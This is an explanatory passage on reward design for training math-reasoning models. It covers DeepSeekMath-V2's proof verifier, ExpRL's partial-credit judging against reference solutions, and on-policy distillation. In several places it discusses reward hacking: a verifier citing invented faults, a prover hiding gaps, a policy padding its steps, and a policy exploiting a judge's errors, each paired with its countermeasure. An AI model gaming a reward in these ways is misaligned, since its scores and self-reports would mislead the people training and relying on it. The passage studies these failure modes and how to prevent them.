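For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a whole proof, describe its faults and then score it. A complete proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. DeepSeek rewarded the verifier during training when its scores agreed with those of human experts.

Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks for correctly scoring a proof 0 even if the fault it cited didn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the cited faults were real and justified the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on the result. The verifier then lost its reward if it invented a fault, even when its score was right.

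DeepSeek used the verifier's score as the main reward for the model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proofs and earned more reward for accurate assessments, which encouraged it to report gaps instead of hiding them. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on new proofs and retrained it with the combined results as labels. With a large amount of computation at test time, the final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

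This was a change of course for DeepSeek, which had rejected learned rewards for reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. The verifier examines the argument in detail but gives one score per proof, so it is not a PRM. No one has to divide the proof into steps, and the model writing the proof can't get extra reward by adding steps. DeepSeek also accepted having to retrain the scorer, which had been one of its objections to PRMs. It had less choice with proofs, because there was no answer key to use instead.

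### Partial credit from a reference solution

Some problems have known solutions but are so hard that the policy never solves them. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. A copy of the untrained model acted as judge, comparing the policy's work with a reference solution that the policy couldn't see. The judge scored the work from 1 to 5, and the score was then rescaled to between 0 and 1.

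One version of the method rewards the score of the whole solution. The other scores the text up to the end of each step and rewards the change:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} s_1 - s_T & \text{if } t = 1 \\ s_t - s_{t-1} & \text{if } t > 1, \end{cases}$$

where $s_t$ is the score after step $t$ and $s_T$ is the final score. If the scores after three steps are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, the advantages are −0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. They add up to zero, so writing more steps doesn't increase the total. But the formula also discourages the first step of any solution that later improves, even if that step was useful.

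Xiang and colleagues used these rewards for only 230 updates, then trained for 500 updates with a verifiable reward for the final answer. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems after both stages.

| First stage of training | Accuracy after the second stage |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 24.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 48.2% |
| Self-distillation | 48.8% |
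| ExpRL, step scores | 51.3% |
| ExpRL, whole-solution scores | 51.9% |

The untrained model averaged 42.5%. Both versions of ExpRL beat the verifiable reward, but scoring individual steps was no better than scoring the whole solution. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving partial credit to wrong solutions rather than from locating the useful steps.

The judge depended heavily on the reference solution. Its error rate on mathematics was 17.8% with the reference, 39.2% without one, and 50.4% with a reference for a different problem, which is about as bad as guessing. This rate is the average of the share of wrong solutions that scored too high and the share of right ones that scored too low. The reference makes the judge harder to fool, and the switch to verifiable rewards limits how long the policy can exploit any remaining errors.

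Solutions in the step-scored version grew steadily longer until they began to reach the limit of 16,384 tokens, then shortened sharply. The program gave no reward to a solution that exceeded the limit. It identified steps by a marker, "###", that the model tends to write between them, so the step reward depended on the policy's own formatting. If a policy stopped writing the marker as it shortened its solutions, the whole solution would become one step with an advantage of $s_1 - s_1 = 0$, and the policy would learn nothing from it, however good it was.

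### Feedback from a teacher on every token

Distillation can provide even denser feedback than a PRM. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a solution and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2, the reward is 1.1 when the teacher gives it 0.6 and −3.0 when the teacher gives it 0.01. PRIME's token rewards have a similar form, but its scorer learns from right and wrong answers, while the teacher here is usually fixed.

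The total reward, averaged over the student's own outputs, is the negative of the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. It is at most zero, and reaches zero only when the two models give every output the same probability. Padding therefore doesn't increase the reward unless the teacher would also pad. But the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its strengths, and it learns nothing new from a teacher with no more knowledge than its own.

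In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the same model that is given the reference solution. In the ExpRL experiments, this worked slightly better than a verifiable reward as a first stage but not as well as the judge's scores. Xiang and colleagues found that the teacher's outputs differ greatly from those of a model without the solution, which may make them hard to imitate. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses self-distillation differently to train agents that search the web. Its method, SSPO, turns the teacher's feedback into weights on the advantage of each search step, so it needs no separate PRM.
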